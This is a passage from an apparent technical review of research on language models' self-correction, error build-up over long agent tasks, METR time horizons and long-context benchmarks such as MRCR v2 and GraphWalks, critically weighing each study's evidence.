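Li found that the more accurate of two models corrected a smaller share of its own errors. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and GPT-3.5 about 66%. When each model reviewed its own wrong solutions without help, DeepSeek-Chat fixed 16.7% and GPT-3.5 26.8%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A slip in multiplication disappears when the model redoes the calculation, but a model that has misread the question may misread it again. The models classified 62% of GPT-3.5's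 errors as calculation mistakes, against 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

The hypothesis is plausible, since the errors a strong model still makes are the ones it finds hard, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168. Three more corrections by DeepSeek-Chat would have closed the gap, and GPT-3.5's 95% confidence interval (20% to 34%) lies inside DeepSeek-Chat's (6% to 35%). The models also labelled their own errors, which is a problem in a study of whether models understand their errors. All three models, including Claude 3 Haiku, are old.

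Whether or not the paradox holds, a stronger model has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. If DeepSeek-Chat had done this to just 6 of its 470 right answers, it would have lost more than it gained from its 5 corrections. Li tested correction only on wrong solutions, so nobody knows how many right answers the model would have changed to wrong ones.

Claude 3 Haiku's results show that fixing mistakes may have little to do with detecting them. In one test, it recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong. In another, it fixed 43 of them, so at least 28 of the solutions it fixed were ones it had accepted when asked directly. Most likely, it solved those problems again and got different answers.

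GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired fewer errors when they were given their own guesses about where the error was. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows DeepSeek-Chat improving from 5 repairs to 8. The test had 30 errors, which is too few for either the declines or the improvement to mean much.

### The self-correction blind spot

All these comparisons test each model on its own errors, so a model with harder errors looks like a worse corrector. They also can't show whether a model fails because it lacks the knowledge to fix an error or because it doesn't use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished these two causes by giving a model the same error in two places.

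In the simplest example the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one condition, the software writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets it continue. The model tested in the example simply stopped there. In the other condition, the same sentence appears in the user's message, and the model replied that the answer is 2. It obviously knew the sum. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

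Tsui measured how much less often models reach the right answer when an error is their own rather than the user's. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's would do so 28.4% of the time when the error is its own. The tests covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions with real errors made by language models. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller but still large blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

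The figure is a ratio between two accuracies on planted errors, not the share of their own errors that models overlook. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, because a model that misses an error in the user's message may still have that knowledge. The result also suggests that the finding has limited practical value, since changing who seemed to have made the error didn't help with roughly nine out of ten natural errors. Natural errors are plausible enough for the model to write them itself, whereas it would hardly ever write a planted error such as "1 + 1 = 3".

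Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The table compares some of the models with reasoning models built on the same base, using the share of planted errors each recovered from, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
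| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These models evidently could correct the planted errors but weren't doing so. "Wait" could still have a downside in everyday use. Every answer in these tests was wrong, so the 89.3% doesn't measure how many right answers the word would lead a model to abandon. Haiku's tendency to replace its Codenames clues shows why that matters.

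### Training data as the cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to the examples that models imitate after pre-training, which rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. In several widely used datasets of this kind, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", and 95% of examples contained at most one. In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 170 of these words.

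To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. On the school mathematics problems it fell from 97.1% to 34.7%, even though more than 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. But it still corrected errors poorly after the training. It recovered from only 36.3% of planted errors in its own mathematics solutions, partly because it recovered from only 55.6% when the user made them.

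This explanation fits what Kou and colleagues found about "wait" spreading through training on written reasoning, and the results of SCoRe and DeepSeek-R1, where rewards changed how a model treated its own mistakes. It is the only explanation for the blind spot whose proponents changed the supposed cause in training and saw the effect largely disappear.

### Role labels as the cause

A second explanation is the labels that a harness puts around each message to tell the model whether it came from the user, the model itself, a tool, or the developer's standing instructions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that these labels are largely why models fail to reject their own wrong claims.

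In one experiment, researchers let a model solve a problem, inserted a wrong claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into its reasoning, and kept 30 problems where it continued without objecting. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they first repeated the same claim as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, attributing the claim to at least one of these other sources significantly raised the rejection rate.

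For two large open models, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the final answer was right:

| Where the wrong claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B rejects it | Qwen2.5-72B final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B rejects it | Llama-3.3-70B final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also as a calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
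| Also in the system's memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Relabelling made the models much more likely to point out the error, but none of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Without relabelling, Llama never rejected the wrong claim but still reached the right answer 70% of the time by silently recalculating. With the memory label, it nearly always rejected the claim but was right less often. With only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, that drop could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real loss of up to 33 points.

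In most of the cases this experiment counts as failures to self-correct, the model therefore corrected the error but didn't mention it. This can still cause problems when a person or another program reads the intermediate steps and accepts 96 as correct. For a user who only needs the final answer, the benefit of mentioning the correction is unproven.

The labels themselves have an effect. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen's rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. Putting the claim in plain brackets raised the rate by 16.7 points, and the memory label raised it by 53.3. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word in the same kind of system message, Qwen rejected only 30.0% of the claims, about as many as with brackets. The label's meaning seems to matter at least as much as the message's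 system role.

Tsui found a sign of the role effect in the internal activations of two small models. He recorded the activations at the end of each planted error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference. When he subtracted this average from the activations as the models ran, they generally corrected more of their own errors, even on question sets he hadn't used to calculate it. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it apparently works by a different mechanism.

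Chen and colleagues regard "Wait" as incidental, because adding the word to a user's message made it work no better. Tsui ran a different test, placing the word in the model's own reply, so the model had to continue the sentence from there.

The role explanation is largely compatible with the one based on training data. A model has to learn what the role labels mean, and Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning teaches it to respond to other people's messages but gives it little practice at disputing its own reasoning. If so, a harness can work around the problem by relabelling text, and a developer can remove it by changing the training examples.

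### Error propagation as the cause

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes the third explanation, that an error in a model's own text grows as the network processes further tokens, until the model can no longer recognise it. If correct, this would favour the architectural view.

Their starting point is the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. A small disturbance in that list changes the next one by an amount described by a matrix $J_t$. Over $T$ steps, the matrices multiply:

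$$F_T = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T$$

If every step enlarged a disturbance by 1%, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. If every step shrank it by 1%, only 37% would be left. The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ measures whether disturbances grow or fade when the whole operation repeats. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" cures it if the word's relative effect on the network, $\kappa$, exceeds

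$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This formula fails where it is needed. For Llama-3-8B, the paper reports $\rho = 1.31$, which puts the threshold at −0.13. Since $\kappa$ is never negative, any word would pass, even one with no effect. The paper claims to reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, but under its own theory there is no blind spot to cure at that value. The proof also derives that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold but concludes that it must be above it.

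The theory doesn't match Tsui's experiment either. It treats the model's own error as an internal disturbance and the user's error as fixed text, but the experiment plants the error as fixed text in both conditions. The argument also doesn't show that a growing disturbance becomes harder to notice. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but its figures for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%.

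A looser version of the idea is more believable. Tsui cites work showing that once a model has made a false statement, the text that follows often agrees with it. But Qwen3's large blind spot is hard to explain by architecture alone, because it appears only when the model runs without written reasoning. The model uses the same layers and attention mechanism with or without that reasoning, but it has learned to produce different text in each mode.

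### What this means for reasoning models

Reasoning models do much better on planted errors. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning that the model recovered more often from an error in its own reply than from one in the user's message. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the wrong claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label. But written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will reject an error. In the same experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B rejected only 53.3% of the wrong claims in its own reasoning, and the memory label raised that rate by 30 points.

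Asking reasoning models to check a finished answer improves their results only slightly. On CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues found marginal gains for the models they class as reasoning models, and the checking took considerable extra time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, among the newest models with usable figures, rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It changed only about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it fixed just 9% of its wrong answers. The most likely reason is that it had already caught the easy errors while working out its first answer, so the remaining errors were ones its own checking had missed.

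None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, so they don't show how often current models overlook their own errors. The blind spot test is also hard for outsiders to repeat on closed models, because it requires writing words into the model's reply, which Tsui notes most of them don't allow. Outsiders can still ask a closed model to recheck a mix of right and wrong answers, then count how many wrong ones it fixes and how many right ones it makes wrong.

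## Whether errors build up over long tasks

In LeCun's compounding formula, every error is permanent, so the chance of success falls towards zero as a task gets longer. Dziri and colleagues worked out a version with recovery, in which the chance of being on track levels off instead. If, at each step, a run that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.001 and one that is off track recovers with probability 0.01, that chance settles at 91%.

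Real tasks involve both repairable and permanent errors. An agent can rewrite a bad paragraph, but it can't restore a deleted file if no copy exists. Suppose that, at those rates, one error in 20 is permanent. The chance of having made no permanent error then halves about every 15,000 steps, compared with about every 700 if all errors were permanent. The decline is still exponential, even if the model repairs all its other errors.

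Both formulas also keep the error rate constant. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, long tasks are harder than either formula predicts.

### Past errors as a cause of new ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether errors build up by giving models a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

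All but the two smallest models in the main experiment got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its trials. The models had to answer directly, without writing out their working. Looking up numbers alone caused almost no errors, and neither did adding two numbers alone. The difficulty was in doing both while keeping a running total.

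The models also made more errors per turn as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was already wrong, so old mistakes didn't automatically count again. The rise could still have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong.

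Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate. Self-conditioning probably occurs because pre-training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong totals.

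For these models, the assumption that errors are independent is false in a way that supports LeCun's case. But when Qwen3 reasoning models wrote out their working, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for right answers instead of likely continuations. The software also removed the working from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models think about each turn afresh. Hiding most of the earlier turns also helped Gemma3 12B, which doesn't reason before answering. This suits the task because the model needs only the latest total, but a programmer may need a decision made hours earlier.

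Asking the models to check the previous total at every turn worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks used so many tokens that they filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

In another experiment, the models received all the words at once, and the team looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below converts their results into error rates, assuming a constant rate per step:

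| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Only the final total counted, so a model could correct a slip without penalty. The last column therefore roughly measures the rate of errors that the model never repairs, which is the rate to use in LeCun's formula. It varies 18-fold between models released in 2025, so it is hard to regard as a fixed property of token-by-token writing. Sinha and colleagues also point out that even small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes.

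A short program would add up the list perfectly, so the task provides little evidence about agents with a code interpreter. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they rest on the team's interpretation of existing annotations, and an agent can repeat a failed action for reasons other than its own past errors.

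### Search agents that stop too early

A search agent may run dozens of searches before it finds anything useful, and the record of its failures stays in the context window. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models on three sets of research questions, and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Giving up:** the agent states that it can't solve the problem.
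- **Uncertain answer:** it gives an answer, but its last reasoning mentions doubts it hasn't resolved.
- **Confident answer:** it believes the answer meets every condition in the question.
- **No answer:** it reaches the context limit or the maximum of 100 turns.

Another language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs.

When models answered wrongly early in a run, they were more often confident. In longer runs, they mostly failed by giving up or by giving a wrong answer they were unsure of, and this happened long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways.

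Question difficulty could explain the pattern by itself, since hard questions lead to both long runs and failures. But the same two endings were common among failed runs even on questions that the model got right in at least four of five attempts. In those cases, the model was able to find the answer and still had room to keep looking. Xia and colleagues also measured the share of steps in each run that were repeated failures or made no progress. For GLM-4.7, among runs of similar length, those with a higher share of such steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively.

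Telling the agents to keep searching had almost no effect. The researchers did this up to twice after an agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. The share of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. On the other two sets of questions, the share changed by at most 0.2 points.

Changing what the agent could see worked much better. The table gives average accuracy over all three sets of questions for some of the methods:

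| What happens to the record | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary whenever it reaches a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Only the latest tool results stay, with summaries when needed | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents search and report back | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 but worse than summaries for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues suggest that only strong agents delegate well. They found a similar pattern with one more model, but the sample is still small for a general rule.

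On BrowseComp, sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%, but the average number of tool calls also rose, from 22 to 57. Some of the gain must come from searching longer, and Xia and colleagues describe such methods as ways of getting a model to spend more effort. Searching longer doesn't always raise accuracy much, though. When the harness summarised Qwen3.5's record at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, inconclusive failures fell from 20.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between repeated experiments. The share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 16% to 38%. In most of the runs where the model would otherwise have given up, it apparently kept searching until it ran out of turns.

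Xia and colleagues used an agent's uncertainty to improve its accuracy. They ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each question, discarded the runs that ended in giving up or in an uncertain answer, and took the most common answer from the rest. Average accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 64.9% when all eight runs counted.

These agents wrote reasoning between searches, so reasoning doesn't always protect a model from the effects of its past failures. The results may differ from the adding task's because the search agents could still see their earlier reasoning, including every remark about being stuck, while the Qwen3 models in that task couldn't, but nobody has tested this directly. The search experiments also can't separate the effect of past failures from that of length as cleanly as the adding task did, because a summary both removes the failures and shortens the context. Xia and colleagues left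 out closed models because their developers usually hide the reasoning.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The compounding formula also predicts how success should fall as tasks get longer. The main source of data is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve of success against length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

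If a failure is equally likely in every minute of a task, success falls exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's data fit this pattern roughly as well as METR's own curve did. On this model, the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

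$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.322\,T_{50}$, so the 80% horizon should be about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The prediction can be compared with three pairs of measurements, all from METR's original task suite. Ord gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for the other two models.

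| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |

Ord considered 25% close enough to 32%, given how noisy the data are. But all three ratios are below 32%, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 17% to 25%. This means agents failed on fairly short tasks more often than they would have at a constant failure rate.

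These models are more than a year old, and METR's suite has since become too easy for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% horizon of 20 hours on that suite would therefore show little more than that the horizon is long. In November METR published a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

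### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a newer analysis of METR's data that adds a second number, $k$, to the curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the old model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which gives quite different success rates for the same 50% horizon:

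| | Task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | 93% | 6% |
| AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | 84% | 20% |
| Humans ($k = 0.37$) | 74% | 31% |

A curve like this could reflect recovery from errors, with humans recovering best, or it could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord raised the first possibility for humans in a 2025 paper and described the second in a footnote.

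Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Overall success is 75% at 10 minutes, 47% at 100 and 44% at 200. The failure rate within each task is constant, but the overall curve drops quickly and then flattens, as if the agent had become more reliable, because the successes at 200 minutes come almost entirely from easy tasks. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

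*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data is used to fit it. Ord's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone.

Repeated runs of the same task give more evidence about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, because each case requires two hours without a fatal error. If the rate falls as the task goes on, the two-hour run is more likely to succeed, since its second hour is safer than its first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records and found that, for the five frontier models in the first data release, two runs of the same task both succeeded more often than they would if the failure rate were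 constant or falling.

Taken at face value, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. Zhao does not claim that much. The same result could arise if the time people need is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. For METR's larger second suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this because they don't include the same task at two lengths. Settling the question would take experiments that vary the length of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did with their word lists.

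The uncertainty matters most for people who need very reliable agents. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. If its failure rate is constant, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about two minutes, but if $k = 0.6$, those tasks would have to be about seven seconds long. Ord calls horizons at such high success rates "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

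Reading records of what agents did gives more direct evidence of recovery. METR's original paper compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 failed runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. This fits the view that correction depends on outside signals, but such a small sample of failures can't show how often either model recovered.

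### Long tasks inside companies

METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, but ordinary work is messier. In Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Figures from AI companies also suggest that agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks than METR's horizons imply. In the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new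 to each task, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold correction would leave METR's horizons about three times as long, but the size of this gap is only a rough estimate because it compares an extrapolation with an adjusted figure.

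## Whether models use all of a long input

An agent on a long task can also fail by missing something already in its context window. Until 2026, most models made poor use of the far end of a million-token window. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is the text's length or its content.

### Early tests of position, length and wording

In the oldest kind of test, the needle in a haystack, a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper, kept the length of the text fixed and moved the document that held the answer. Models were most accurate when that document came first or last and least accurate when it was in the middle. This effect may no longer occur for simple facts. A Google study, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered such questions very accurately wherever the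 fact appeared, even in a document that nearly filled the context window.

RULER (2024) varied the input length and used harder tasks. Some of its 13 tasks required models to follow a chain of references or combine information scattered through the text. The survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that at 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba 1.5 Large stayed above 90%, while GPT-4 scored 81.2%.

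In a plain needle test, the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. NoLiMa (2025) used questions that avoid this overlap. For example, if the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question might be who has been to Dresden. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster than in plain needle tests.

The database company Chroma named context rot in a 2025 report on 18 models. Chroma kept the task simple while lengthening the text, and also added misleading sentences that resembled the answer. But Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that all these studies changed length and content together, since a longer text also contains more that could be mistaken for the answer.

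### Eight identical requests in a million tokens

The long-context test that developers now quote most is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, short for multi-round coreference resolution. It works like this:

1. The test builds a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a letter about bees or a poem about rain, and receives them.
2. Eight of the requests are identical, but each gets a different reply. The conversation might contain eight poems about rain.
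3. At the end, the prompt asks for one of them by number, for instance the sixth.
4. The model has to reproduce that poem. The score measures how closely its reply matches the original.

A model can find all eight poems by matching the words "poem about rain", but it has to get their order right to identify the sixth. A model that found all eight and then guessed would pick the right one 12.5% of the time. Its score would be slightly higher, because a wrong poem would still share some words with the right one.

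The table gives the developers' own scores near one million tokens.

| Developer | Length of conversation | Scores, older models first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-5.4 36.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%, GPT-6 Astra 96.3% |
| Anthropic | 1 million | Claude Sonnet 4.5 18.5%, Opus 4.6 76.0%, Sonnet 4.6 65.8% |
| Google | 1 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.4%, 3 Pro 26.3%, 3.1 Pro 26.3%, 3.5 Flash 26.6%, 3.6 Flash 54.0% |

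OpenAI published the scores for Sol and Astra when it launched Astra. *Long Context Benchmarks* relays the scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, and the rest are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports 78.3% for Opus 4.6 instead of 76.0%, and both figures come from Anthropic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore doing little better than guessing at a million tokens in 2025, while GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September 2026. Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts, though he described the launch benchmarks as self-reported.

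Scores on shorter conversations were a poor predictor of scores near a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 79.3% at 128,000 to 256,000, then dropped to 57.5% and 36.6% in the two longest ranges. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, performed almost identically up to 256,000 tokens, but its context window ended there, so it couldn't be tested at the lengths where GPT-5.4's score dropped. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens, up from 77.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two models scored the same at a million.

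Scores are harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Google tests its models at exactly one million tokens, whereas OpenAI's range includes conversations half as long. Each company uses its own version of the test, and OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists scores of 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9% for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, depending on who ran the test and how they averaged the results. Google reported 71.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 at 128,000 tokens in July and 81.5% a month later in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), although both documents name the same model and test. A ten-point gap between two companies' models could easily come from differences in how they were tested.

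The jump from 36.6% to 96.3% is too large to explain that way, but the evidence for it comes only from OpenAI. Independent testers have checked some older models. The testing site Context Arena gave Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, close to the 26.3% Google reported.

None of the three series shows a fall from one generation to the next, but developers choose which results to print. Google's document for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports 97.0% at 128,000 tokens but omits the million-token score, which its predecessor's document included. OpenAI's table leaves the long-context cells for Claude and Gemini blank. Cheaper models remain far behind the best ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists 21.3% for that model at a million tokens and 35.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 128,000.

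### What finding a passage leaves untested

A perfect MRCR score would show only that a model can find a passage that someone has described to it. When a client asks whether a long contract is safe to sign, the model has to notice the problematic clause without being told what or where it is, and often has to combine it with another clause.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine information from different parts of a long input. The prompt contains a very long list of one-way links between points, such as A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, followed by one of two kinds of question. A "parents" question asks which points link to a given point. For D the answer is B, which the model can find in one pass through the list. A "BFS" (breadth-first search) question asks which points are a set number of links from a starting point. D and E are two links from A, but the model has to find B and C before it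 can look up the links to D and E. The question about where Ana's manager works also requires one lookup before the next, and a single attention layer can't answer it reliably.

The score, F1, combines the share of the answer's points that are right with the share of all the right points that the answer includes. A model that lists eight of the ten right points and no wrong ones scores 89 out of 100.

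Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. With a million tokens of links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents questions. Its score on BFS questions fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists the older Opus 4.6 at 71.1 on parents and around 40 on BFS at a million tokens. That comparison is uncertain because the same line gives GPT-5.2 a million-token score, although its context window is much smaller. If the Opus figures are right, both skills improved quickly during 2026, but following links is still harder than looking them up.

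Some tasks are hard even when the input is far shorter than the model's limit. In the experiment on recursive language models, GPT-5 scored 0.1% when it had to compare pairs of entries in 32,000 tokens. The questions in AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, require reasoning across several documents, but each document set is only about 100,000 tokens long, so a good score would leave nine tenths of a million-token window untested.

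In Google's results, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0% on MRCR, a retrieval test, at 128,000 tokens, but 34.0% on GDP.pdf, which tests expert-level understanding of PDF documents. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 28.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra 24.7% on GDP.pdf. Its questions can be difficult for many reasons besides length, including charts and specialist knowledge, so the gap doesn't measure context rot. But it does show that a retrieval score predicts little about how well a model works with real documents.

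Longer inputs sometimes lower scores only slightly. On LongBench Pro, a test of document understanding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 with 8,000 tokens and 71.8 with 256,000, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. The same model scored only about 58% on MRCR with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. How much a long text hurts performance depends heavily on the question, and MRCR may be harder than most reading because it requires telling eight near-identical passages apart.

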